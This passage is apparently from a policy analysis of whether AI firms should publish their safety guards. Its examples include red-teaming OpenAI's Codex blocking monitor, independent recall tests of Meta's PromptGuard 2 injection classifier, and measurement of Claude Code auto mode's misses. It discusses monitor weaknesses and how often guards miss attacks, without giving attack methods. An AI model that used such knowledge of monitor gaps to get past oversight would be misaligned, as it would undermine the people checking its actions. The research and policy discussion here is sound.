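Some evidence suggests that openness has helped. monika_j and Occhipinti (2026), in *Lessons From Red-teaming Auto-review, OpenAI's Blocking Monitor*, analysed the public Codex code and reported weaknesses to OpenAI, which fixed several of them. They might have found some of these without the code, and attackers can read it too. Any harm would be harder to detect, because attackers have no reason to report what they learn from the code. This one case therefore doesn't show whether publication helps defenders more than attackers.

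There is stronger evidence that openness produces better measurements. Because Meta released PromptGuard 2, Fomin and Liu could each test it on data that Meta hadn't chosen. Both found much lower recall than Meta's main figure, though Liu also confirmed that false alarms were rare. Outsiders can't test Chrome's injection classifier on its own this way. But they can sometimes measure a guard without its code. Ji and colleagues measured auto mode's misses by giving Claude Code tasks and recording what auto mode allowed.

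A company can also show its defences to selected testers without publishing them. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute access to the policies behind ChatGPT agent's biological monitors, and Anthropic worked with Apollo Research on auto mode. This lets experts look for weaknesses while keeping the details from attackers. But the company may still control what the public learns. Readers have only the miss rates Anthropic chose to publish from Apollo's work on auto mode.

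Staufer and colleagues faced a similar problem, since a list of poorly documented agents could point attackers to easy targets. They judged that the benefits outweighed this risk, partly because everything in the Index was already public. They also concluded that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that policymakers may need to set structured requirements. Requiring designers to publish test-set sizes and false-alarm rates would fill several gaps in the table without revealing how attacks work.
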